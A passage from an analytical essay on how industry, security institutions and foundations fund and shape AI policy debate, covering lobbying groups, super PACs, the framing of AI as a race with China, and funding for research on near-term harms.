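Synthetic data is one of their examples of avoidance. Privacy laws generally protect information about identifiable people. A company that trains a model on records generated by another program can argue that those laws don't apply because the records don't describe real people, even if the program learned from real people's data. The technique can also protect privacy, and the company may present it that way.

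The main example of changing future law is the testing of AI models. Several companies have promised to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. They describe the tests as rigorous, which makes the promises look dependable. But when legislators propose binding rules, the same companies point out that the science of testing is young. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of the California bill in 2024 that this "nascency" was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that the science was "nascent" and needed public investment. Yew and Judge think the resulting research makes voluntary promises look more credible and holds off binding rules.

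The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, because a test can be good enough to make a company cautious and still too crude to support a fine in court. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei also wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, which a determined opponent of regulation would be unlikely to write. Yew and Judge argue that a safety technique can protect the public and serve a company's legal strategy at the same time, and that policymakers tend to hear only about the protection. They do not claim that the techniques fail or that companies adopt them in bad faith.

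People who make this case have a firmer example in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. In 2021, Google asked the European Union to exempt such software from the AI Act because of its importance to innovation, and the final law largely does so. Many people with no stake in Google wanted the same thing, so the exemption does not show that Google's request was decisive.

### American Edge and the campaign against SB 1047

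The American Edge Project is the simplest case of a company paying for a message. As a 501(c)(4) group, it does not have to name its donors, but *Working the Refs*, by the Tech Transparency Project, found from its tax return that it had received a single gift, of $4 million, between December 2019 and October 2020. Facebook, now called Meta, had already said it was contributing, so the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog critical of large technology companies, concluded that Facebook was the only funder. Meta paid the group $38 million for the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. Transformer gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving, which also has a side in this dispute.

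American Edge had 24 member organisations, which made it look like a broad alliance. The group first warned that new laws might make the American technology industry lose its "competitive edge", and later applied the same warning to AI. Between 6 and 7.5 million people saw a set of its Facebook ads. It used many of them to ask Americans to write to their representatives against "anti-innovation legislation", without specifying which legislation. A template letter included a warning that China was extending its lead in AI patents.

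Meta had used this argument before American Edge existed. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2025 American Edge's chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. When Meta launched its own effort to elect sympathetic state politicians, its vice-president for public policy, Brian Rice, also complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", according to PYMNTS.

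In The Washington Post's *Facebook-funded American Edge waged a war against regulation*, Kelly defended the group's disclosure by saying it had displayed Facebook's name prominently on its website's front page since launch. But its ads and opinion pieces did not mention the connection, and someone who sees an ad is unlikely to look up the sponsor's website. The group would not have existed without Meta's money, so it hardly matters whether the money changed its views.

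The campaign against SB 1047, the California bill that Amodei wrote about, came from investors. The bill would have required safety testing of the most powerful AI models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm was open about its opinion, and one of its partners, Martin Casado, argued in a signed post that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understood what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

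Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Several California members of Congress had also written to him against the bill, and some academics were sceptical of regulating risks that nobody had yet observed, so the campaign may not explain the veto. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* makes a narrower point about consistency, noting that in the summer of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the federal government, while large parts of the industry fought a bill that covered only a narrow class of models.

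In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind such campaigns that countries should give up safety oversight to win the AI race and thereby become secure. Abiri thinks the security problem is real but calls for stronger regulation in response.

News coverage gives some idea of how common these arguments are. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, read 100 news articles for signs of industry influence and for the arguments used to justify it. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked 25 of the articles from a collection about capture. Among the other 75, all from Reuters, the shares were 13% and 11%. The coding also required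 a lot of judgement. The two readers of each article, working separately, chose exactly the same mechanisms of influence for only 21 of the 100, and they settled the rest by discussion.

### Two think tanks

American Edge and the SB 1047 website were advertising efforts. The evidence on think tanks that publish research is harder to interpret, as a dispute over the EU's AI Act shows.

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, which estimated that the draft law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. The centre belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies. The estimate drew on figures from a study that researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, helped write for the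 European Commission.

The CEPS researchers replied that September, in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act*, that their figure for compliance costs, up to 17% of the investment in an AI system, was for a company that wasn't already doing any of the required work. The figure also applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be a small minority. Applying it more widely made the law look far more expensive than the original study had suggested.

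CEPS had its own reason to object, because the Commission had paid for the study and was using it to defend the law. Readers can check the arithmetic without judging anyone's motives. Company money may do more to explain why the centre studied the Act's cost rather than the harm it might prevent, though a think tank devoted to innovation might have picked that question anyway.

The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank and consultancy, depends unusually heavily on money from one technology founder. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports and the New Statesman reported that Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, had given or pledged more than £250 million to it since 2021. The institute wants governments to adopt AI quickly and join up their data, including health records. Oracle sells databases and health-record software. Former staff told the reporters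 that the institute had become too close to Oracle, while the institute said the two were separate organisations.

Ellison's support was public knowledge. The case only partly fits the charge that company money turns research against regulation, because the institute mainly argues that governments should use more AI, not that they should regulate it less. Blair was keen on large government databases long before Ellison's gifts, and tried to introduce national identity cards as prime minister. The money has had a clearer effect on the institute's size. Few think tanks can afford to place advisers with governments around the world, and the ideas these advisers bring suit the interests of Ellison's company.

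### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

In 2026 OpenAI paid for a campaign in favour of regulation, and its critics objected to that too. On 9 January the company and Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, announced their support for a California ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the measure merged two rival proposals and would require companies to use age checks, prevent emotional manipulation of children and give parents more control. The alliance surprised many people. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* notes that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before.

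A new group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, then asked child-safety organisations around the country to endorse policy proposals without telling them that OpenAI was behind the coalition. The San Francisco Standard broke the story, and Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that at least two organisations withdrew their support when they found out. One organiser described "a very grimy feeling". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had pledged $10 million to advance the measure.

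Despite Wilkins's headline, this was a political campaign, and the groups it approached were advocates whose names would help it. These accounts don't show OpenAI secretly paying for anyone's research. The company had openly backed the measure from the start, but the coalition hid that OpenAI was paying to make support for the measure look independent.

In March a group of critics wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, said that the measure's protections for children were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had by then sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations among teenagers. A company facing such lawsuits has an obvious reason to prefer a law it helped to write.

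OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, asks campaign groups to "be honest about whom they represent" and to avoid astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous popular one. The coalition's approach to child-safety groups would have violated these standards, though the post does not mention the coalition.

### Money on both sides

The post mainly responded to questions about Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch in August 2025. By April 2026, the super PAC and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios's *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The table compares Leading the Future with three related or rival groups, using figures from Axios and from Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

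| Group | Message | Largest known donors by mid-2026 | Must it name its donors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (super PAC) | One national framework with light rules, to stay ahead of China | Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each | Yes |
| Build American AI (501(c)(4)) | Federal rules instead of state ones | Leading the Future | No |
| Innovation Council Action (501(c)(4)) | Support for the Trump administration's AI agenda | None disclosed | No |
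| Public First Action (501(c)(4)) | Safeguards and transparency | Anthropic, $20 million | No |

Build American AI does the most to promote policy arguments, as opposed to candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported at its launch that it would run issue ads aimed at Congress and the states. Together with Leading the Future, it ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, which would override state AI laws.

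OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs and does not direct Leading the Future, and that the Brockmans gave their money personally. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, gave Transformer a different impression in May, when he texted that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders made all the decisions. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president. The distinction between a company's money and its co-founder's $25 million is not much help to someone trying to work out who is behind an ad.

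The messages have sometimes reached the public without a named sponsor. In June Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on the social network X. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Most of the posts carried no sign of payment, though one was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI. Model Republic had to infer most of the payments, and it has ties to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against AI companies.

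Public First Action shows that company money can also fund calls for tighter rules. Anthropic is its only disclosed donor, but the group had more than $50 million in hand by April, so others have evidently given a great deal. Anthropic barred the group from using its $20 million to influence federal elections. Public First Action still passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, and Transformer concluded in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that this money must have come from undisclosed donors. Leading the Future, by contrast, named the donors behind its election spending. Transformer's criticism carries some weight because its main funder is much closer to Public First Action's side of the argument.

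Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats all this as a single effort. It counts more than $180 million from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few rich individuals for the 2026 midterms, although OpenAI denies giving to any super PAC. The center campaigns for limits on political money, so the total is what matters for its purposes. But adding Anthropic's gift to Andreessen's hides that they paid for opposite messages.

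### The industry's replies

Companies' most respectable defence is that they know things regulators don't. Wei and colleagues agree and call some industry participation desirable because governments need the technical knowledge. If this fully explained companies' participation, they should stand out for the evidence they bring.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal material.

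This weakens the expertise defence but does not refute it. An engineer who explains how a model behaves may have nothing to cite, and Tran and colleagues counted references without judging how useful they were. Their results also count against one version of the capture theory, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material, because they found little sign that public comments alone do this. Private meetings leave no comparable record, so Tran and colleagues could not study what companies bring to them.

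Companies also disagree, which makes it hard to identify a single industry position. Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called such controls "misguided". OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have come to disagree over state laws. In 2026 OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, another AI safety law, after spending millions against the politician who had sponsored it. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act.

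These disagreements are a weaker defence of the industry than they seem. Rivalry keeps any one company from controlling the debate, but it also lets outsiders see whether a group's message changes with its backers' interests, and here it apparently did. One innocent explanation is that Build American AI endorsed the Illinois bill only after it had passed, when opposing it had little point. These are also campaign groups, which can change course more freely than a think tank with a decade of publications to defend.

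The defence that best fits think tanks is that many opponents of regulation held their views before any AI company paid them. Some also distrust the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because it could be captured by powerful AI firms or by professions that feel threatened by AI, such as law and medicine. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hurried lawmakers will turn to dominant technology companies for expertise, and that these companies are "not disinterested". In 1971, before there was an AI industry to fund such work, the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that established firms use regulation to keep out competitors.

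Company money can make a difference even when the people it funds are sincere. A free-market economist would probably have opposed the AI Act without company money, but would have had no research staff or press office to help.

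## The case that security institutions make competition with China the main concern

Defence departments and intelligence agencies exist to deal with other states, so they judge a new technology partly by whether a rival has more of it. They put the same kind of question to the institutes that work for them. A defence department might well pay for a study of how quickly China's navy could put AI into its submarines, but it is unlikely to commission one on whether hiring software discriminates against women, because that is another department's responsibility. Researchers can answer every question honestly and still produce a body of reports that presents AI mainly as a contest between states.

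Security institutions could make competition with China the main concern without anyone paying for a conclusion. This makes the explanation more plausible than some of the charges against philanthropists and companies. It is also harder to test, because an institute with a security mission would probably write about China whoever funded it.

### From China's 2017 plan to the National Security Commission

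In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed at once. An early American article framing AI as a competition with China was sponsored content in The Atlantic, according to Transformer. In it, Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history".

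Sam Altman of OpenAI also described AI as a competition with China that year. He told American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", so not everyone in the security world believed what they heard about China.

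Transformer's history of the race narrative previewed a paper that its writer was working on with Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, and two researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Coleman Snell. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also funded work at CSET and RAND, which both appear in the history.

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and let it spend up to $10 million of Defense Department money. According to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress told it to examine AI in terms of "national competitiveness" and the means of keeping a technological advantage, along with military risks, ethics and several other subjects. The law therefore set much of the commission's focus on competition before it had hired anyone.

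Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired NSCAI, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. Its 15 members also included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jason Matheny of CSET. Fox Business' *Former Google CEO* noted that serving executives of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon all had seats. The four companies later shared a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. The executives were obvious people to ask about computing, but they also stood to gain if the government bought more of it.

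Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told two House subcommittees that America's technological lead was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. They thought China could overtake it in AI within a decade. They recommended that the government:

- double civilian funding for AI research every year, to reach $32 billion a year by 2026;
- set up a technology council in the White House under the vice president;
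- make the armed forces ready to use AI widely by 2025;
- stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips;
- coordinate with allies to control exports of the machines that make such chips.

The commission also drafted bills and executive orders, which made its advice easy to adopt. Congress put some of the commission's earlier proposals into the annual defence law before the final report came out.

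Schmidt and colleagues covered much besides China, including disinformation, biosecurity, privacy and the rights of people harmed by government AI systems. They wanted talks with rivals on preventing crises, and a promise from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But competition with China affected how they argued for other policies. They wanted reliable AI partly because commanders would not adopt systems they couldn't trust, and they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because they considered it neither feasible nor in America's current interests.

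### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission closed in October 2021, and that same month Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to make recommendations on America's "long-term global competitiveness". SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) named Work as a board member. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive. In *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, he told senators that SCSP was modelled on a late-1950s study project led by Henry Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller, and that Kissinger had urged the group to copy it.

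Schmidt is SCSP's chair and major funder, according to Goldman's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* (2025). SCSP is a subsidiary of the Schmidt family's foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. The foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022) records $2.0 million of spending on SCSP in 2021, the year SCSP launched. ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* lists the foundation's 2024 assets as $1.59 billion, so SCSP is unlikely to run short of money while Schmidt stays interested.

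Schmidt set up SCSP to promote a view of AI he already held, so it makes little sense to ask whether this money changed the institution's view. The money kept the commission's work going after its public funding ended.

SCSP also brings together people who would gain if officials accepted its view. At its 2025 AI+ Expo in Washington, Lockheed Martin staged demonstrations and OpenAI promoted a model it had just installed at a government laboratory. Schmidt described a defence built on drone swarms and said many of the companies wanting to build it were "here at our show". He wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to them. The Red Cross also had a booth, where it asked visitors whether AI makes wars better or worse.

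### Gifts from contractors and foreign governments

Older foreign-policy institutes take money from a wider range of interested donors. In January 2025 the Quincy Institute launched a tracker covering roughly five years of gifts to 50 leading American think tanks.

| Source of gifts | Total | Largest givers | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large defence contractors | At least $34.7 million | Northrop Grumman, $5.6 million; Lockheed Martin, $2.6 million; Mitsubishi, $2.1 million | Atlantic Council, $10.2 million; CNAS, $6.6 million; CSIS, $4.1 million |
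| Foreign governments | More than $110 million | United Arab Emirates, $16.7 million; United Kingdom, $15.5 million; Qatar, $9.1 million | Atlantic Council, $20.8 million; Brookings, $17.1 million; German Marshall Fund, $16.1 million |

The Quincy Institute's mission is to move American foreign policy away from war and towards diplomacy, so it has an interest in showing that more hawkish institutes take money from arms makers. Its figures rely heavily on what think tanks disclose, and 18 of the 50 disclosed no donors, so the true totals are probably higher.

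The contractors' gifts average about $140,000 a year for each think tank, although three institutes received 60% of the money. Most of the total was not given specifically for work on AI. A missile manufacturer benefits from almost any rivalry between great powers, so AI is unlikely to be the subject on which its gifts have the most influence.

Foreign governments do not all want the same thing from American AI policy. The United Arab Emirates has been trying to buy large numbers of advanced American chips, which gives it an interest in looser export rules. An institute funded by both the Emirates and an American contractor could easily have donors who disagree about chip exports.

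### The case for the competition frame

People who see AI as a contest with China have good arguments that do not depend on who pays them. The simplest is military. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2021 that people without AI of their own could not react quickly enough to cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile raids run by AI. If so, a country needs AI to defend itself even if it dislikes arms races. The AI Security Institute's December test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a hardened network, has since made the argument more concrete for cyberattacks.

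The commission's leaders also warned that the United States had come to rely almost entirely on foreign factories for the most advanced chips. Most of these factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so a blockade could cut off the supply of chips for both civilian and military AI.

In a September 2026 advisory, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. The accusation supports the fear that an American lead is easy to lose, but a company that learns from a rival's outputs is still behind that rival, even if it is close.

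The most ambitious argument concerns what happens to whoever comes first. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call it the dominance doctrine. It has three steps:

1. AI systems take over AI research, so progress speeds up and the leader's advantage grows instead of shrinking.
2. The leader uses its systems to develop new weapons and defences, perhaps including cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating.
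3. The leader can then disarm its rivals cheaply, or threaten to, and shut down their AI programmes.

Andrea Miotti, one of the paper's writers, runs a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, but the paper's summary is fair to people who want to win the race. It also identifies their riskiest assumption, that the winner can control what it has built. People who focus on catastrophic risk often accept the first step of the argument but expect everyone to lose.

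Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, doubts the first step as well, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That is good evidence that leads have not lasted so far. It is weaker evidence about a future in which AI does the research, and the doctrine depends only on leads lasting in that future.

### Whether China is racing

Critics of the frame argue that China is competing over something other than AGI. Transformer reports that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through existing industries, a policy known as diffusion, and to help with slow growth and an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 only promises to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the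 steam engine and electricity, which had no single winner.

The Chinese government also does not appear to be leading an attempt to build AGI. It has not pooled the country's computing power in a single programme, as such an attempt would probably require. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways because of industry constraints and the government's priorities.

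*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". It also warns that China may feel compelled to race if that story becomes widely accepted.

Computing power is a more physical test of whether China is sprinting for superintelligence. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A country sprinting for superintelligence would surely want more computing power than that.

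However, China might want more and be unable to get it. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and American rules limit what China can import. At a Johns Hopkins debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was bans on advanced chips. The small data centre could therefore mean either that China isn't racing or that American controls are holding it back. China's talk of diffusion could also reflect a sensible strategy for a country short of chips.

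Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, shows how much America's lead over China in computing power depends on policy. It estimates that strict enforcement of chip controls would give America 12 times China's computing power in 2027, rather than six times. If Washington instead let Chinese firms rent American computing, the lead would fall to three or five times by 2030, depending on how many chips China made for itself.

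American and Chinese sources both use the language of a race. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, then leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, found that China's state news agency had celebrated the same model as putting China in the lead. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu were more sober and noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

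The evidence is strongest against the claim that Beijing has a crash programme to build superintelligence first. Leading in AI was the stated aim of China's 2017 plan, and the evidence does not show that China is uninterested in doing so. A country could gain a great deal of power without building the most capable model if it put AI into its factories, ports and armed forces faster than anyone else.

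### Opposite policies from the same frame

American officials also disagree about what would count as winning the AI race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts how early concern about anyone misusing advanced AI narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. Officials thought China could misuse AI or reach AGI first. Several officials with ties to CSET then worked on the October 2022 chip controls, which aimed to slow China's military modernisation, according to *The LLM Mirage* (2026).

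Donald Trump's administration still treated AI as a race with China but changed most of the policy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". If winning means market share, an embargo looks self-defeating, because it leaves Chinese customers to Chinese suppliers. The table draws on Transformer, Rhodium Group and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that reviews American policy documents.

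| Date | American policy | How it was supposed to help beat China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Deny China the hardware for military AI |
| January 2025 | Revoke Biden's executive order on AI | Free American companies from rules that Chinese ones might not face |
| May 2025 | Announce the end of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the worldwide spread of chips and models | Get more countries to use American technology |
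| January 2026 | Consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal | Keep China dependent on American chips |
| November 2026 | Stop Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres | Deny China computing power again |

The last rule came days before Trump left to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, and after leaks about a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The administration still believed in the race, but it had moved some way back towards the older idea of how to win it.

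Companies divide along similar lines. At an event reported in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted some controls but wanted American technology to spread worldwide. Senator Ted Cruz cited competition with China to argue against regulating AI at home. By May 2026, China had become an "all-purpose bogeyman" invoked against slowing down, according to *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026).

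Some security hawks think the commercial version of the AI race has little to do with security. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that favours a strong nuclear deterrent, complained that Trump's AI Action Plan lacks "geopolitical perspective" and mentions China only twice, although "Winning the Race" is in its title. Security institutions would not need to make this complaint if they controlled how the race is described. Technology investors with posts in the White House shaped the plan at least as much as security institutions did.

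Treating competition with China as the main concern can even support restraint. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, treats the race between the two superpowers as real and worries that almost nothing controls it. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic as wanting to slow its own frontier development but believing that the United States can safely do so only if China slows down too. For Anthropic, chip controls are therefore partly a safety measure.

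### What a funder can buy

Paying a think tank to write about a race with China doesn't secure a particular policy, because funders who want America to win can disagree about how. Nvidia and Anthropic both want America to win, but they want opposite rules on chip exports. A drone maker gains if winning means equipping the armed forces, while a chipmaker gains if it means selling abroad. To tell whether money has influenced an institute, it is more useful to look at what the institute thinks winning requires, and whether that changes when its donors change, than at whether it writes about a race.

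Many institutes would also present China as the main concern without being paid to, because doing so helps their proposals pass. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was "an open secret in DC" that almost any proposal will go through if its backers mention China. An institute that wants more research funding, more visas for engineers or better schools can cite a Chinese threat to justify each of them, as the NSCAI did.

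Institutes sometimes reject the idea of an AI race even when their funders might be expected to favor it. CNAS is among the largest recipients of donations from defense contractors, but *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre, one of its leading researchers, argued that there was no AI arms race, although military competition in AI still carried risks. Transformer named two other grantees of its own main funder among the institutions that had helped promote the idea of a race to the Biden administration.

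*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), written for a Vienna institute as part of its cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, rejects the idea of a race even more plainly in its subtitle, "The Race That Isn't One". A small neutral country has no prospect of winning such a race, so the ministry may have found this conclusion easier to accept than the Pentagon would. The subject is still the one a defence ministry would choose, and the paper's keywords include military AI, semiconductor chokepoints and competition between the United States and China.

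## The case that near-term harms lose out for lack of money

The AI Now Institute, Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) study harm that AI is already doing. They argue that governments give this harm too little attention, and put future risks ahead of it, because the people who document it have fewer and smaller funders and because warnings about future systems draw attention away.

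Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, made the second complaint at a digital rights conference in June 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that she called talk of existential risk a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner, then at Human Rights Watch and now an adviser to AI Now, wanted to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and lost privacy. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

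The claim about money and the claim about attention need different evidence. An institute can lack money even if nothing has distracted its funders, and a well-funded one can still lose a legislator's attention to a more frightening subject.

### Who pays

Academics often use the term "critical AI research" for work on bias, surveillance, exploited labour and who holds power over the technology. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an American federal agency, is one public funder of this work, but its spending has been tiny by the standards of AI. The NEH launched a programme on AI in October 2023 and reported awards of about $3.7 million in its early period. In April 2024 it gave 19 projects a total of $1.9 million, or $100,000 each on average.

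Some of the $3.7 million paid for new AI tools for humanities scholars and for teaching people to use AI, so even this small sum overstates what the agency spent on studying harm. Much of the research it supports is scholarship with no particular audience in Congress, so these grants are a poor guide to how much money think tanks have for influencing policy.

Foundations have since promised far more. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security. Each foundation makes its own "aligned" grants, and there is also a pooled fund. The Associated Press' *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence* described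 the aim as weakening rich developers' control over the technology.

The table shows three rounds of funding, based on the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* and Humanity AI's (2026) September announcement of an open call.

| Round | Date | Total | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
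| MacArthur's aligned grants | February 2026 | $10 million | AI Now, Brookings and the London School of Economics, $2 million each; New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, $1 million each; Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, $500,000 each |
| First grants from the pooled fund | May 2026 | $8 million | $3 million for a project led by Data & Society; $500,000 each to ten groups, including AI Now, DAIR and the Council on Foreign Relations |
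| Open call from the pooled fund | September 2026 | $10 million | Community-led projects in education, work and culture |

The Ford Foundation's headline figure of $18 million includes the open call, so the three rounds total $28 million. Grants by the other nine foundations would add to this. Still, Coefficient Giving made a single grant of $36 million to Redwood Research in November 2025, though Redwood is a technical organisation, not a think tank.

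Policy institutes will probably get little from the open call. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) seeks applicants who "have not typically seen themselves" as shaping AI's impact, and it leaves out democracy and security, the two priorities closest to what think tanks do. Data & Society's $3 million is also earmarked, for a project on how communities can have a say in AI, beginning with meetings in public libraries. That may be a good use of the money, but it won't lead to many more researchers testifying before Senate committees.

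### Rules on corporate gifts

These institutes are poorer partly because they turn money down. The AI Now Institute takes nothing from corporate donors, including the technology companies it studies, and relies on foundation grants. Data & Society, which began in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft, has a looser rule. Microsoft made its last grant in 2017, and the institute's founder, danah boyd, has worked at Microsoft Research since 2009. Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) describes a policy dating from January 2020, under which staff consider each donor's ethics, the other groups it supports and the conditions it attaches. The institute refuses donors whose conduct clearly conflicts with its values or whose money might cast doubt on its independence, but the statement does not ban corporate donors in general.

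Data & Society also refuses gifts from donors who hide their identity from the institute, though donors can stay anonymous to the public. It publishes its tax returns and audited accounts and lists gifts above $10,000, which is much more than the law requires.

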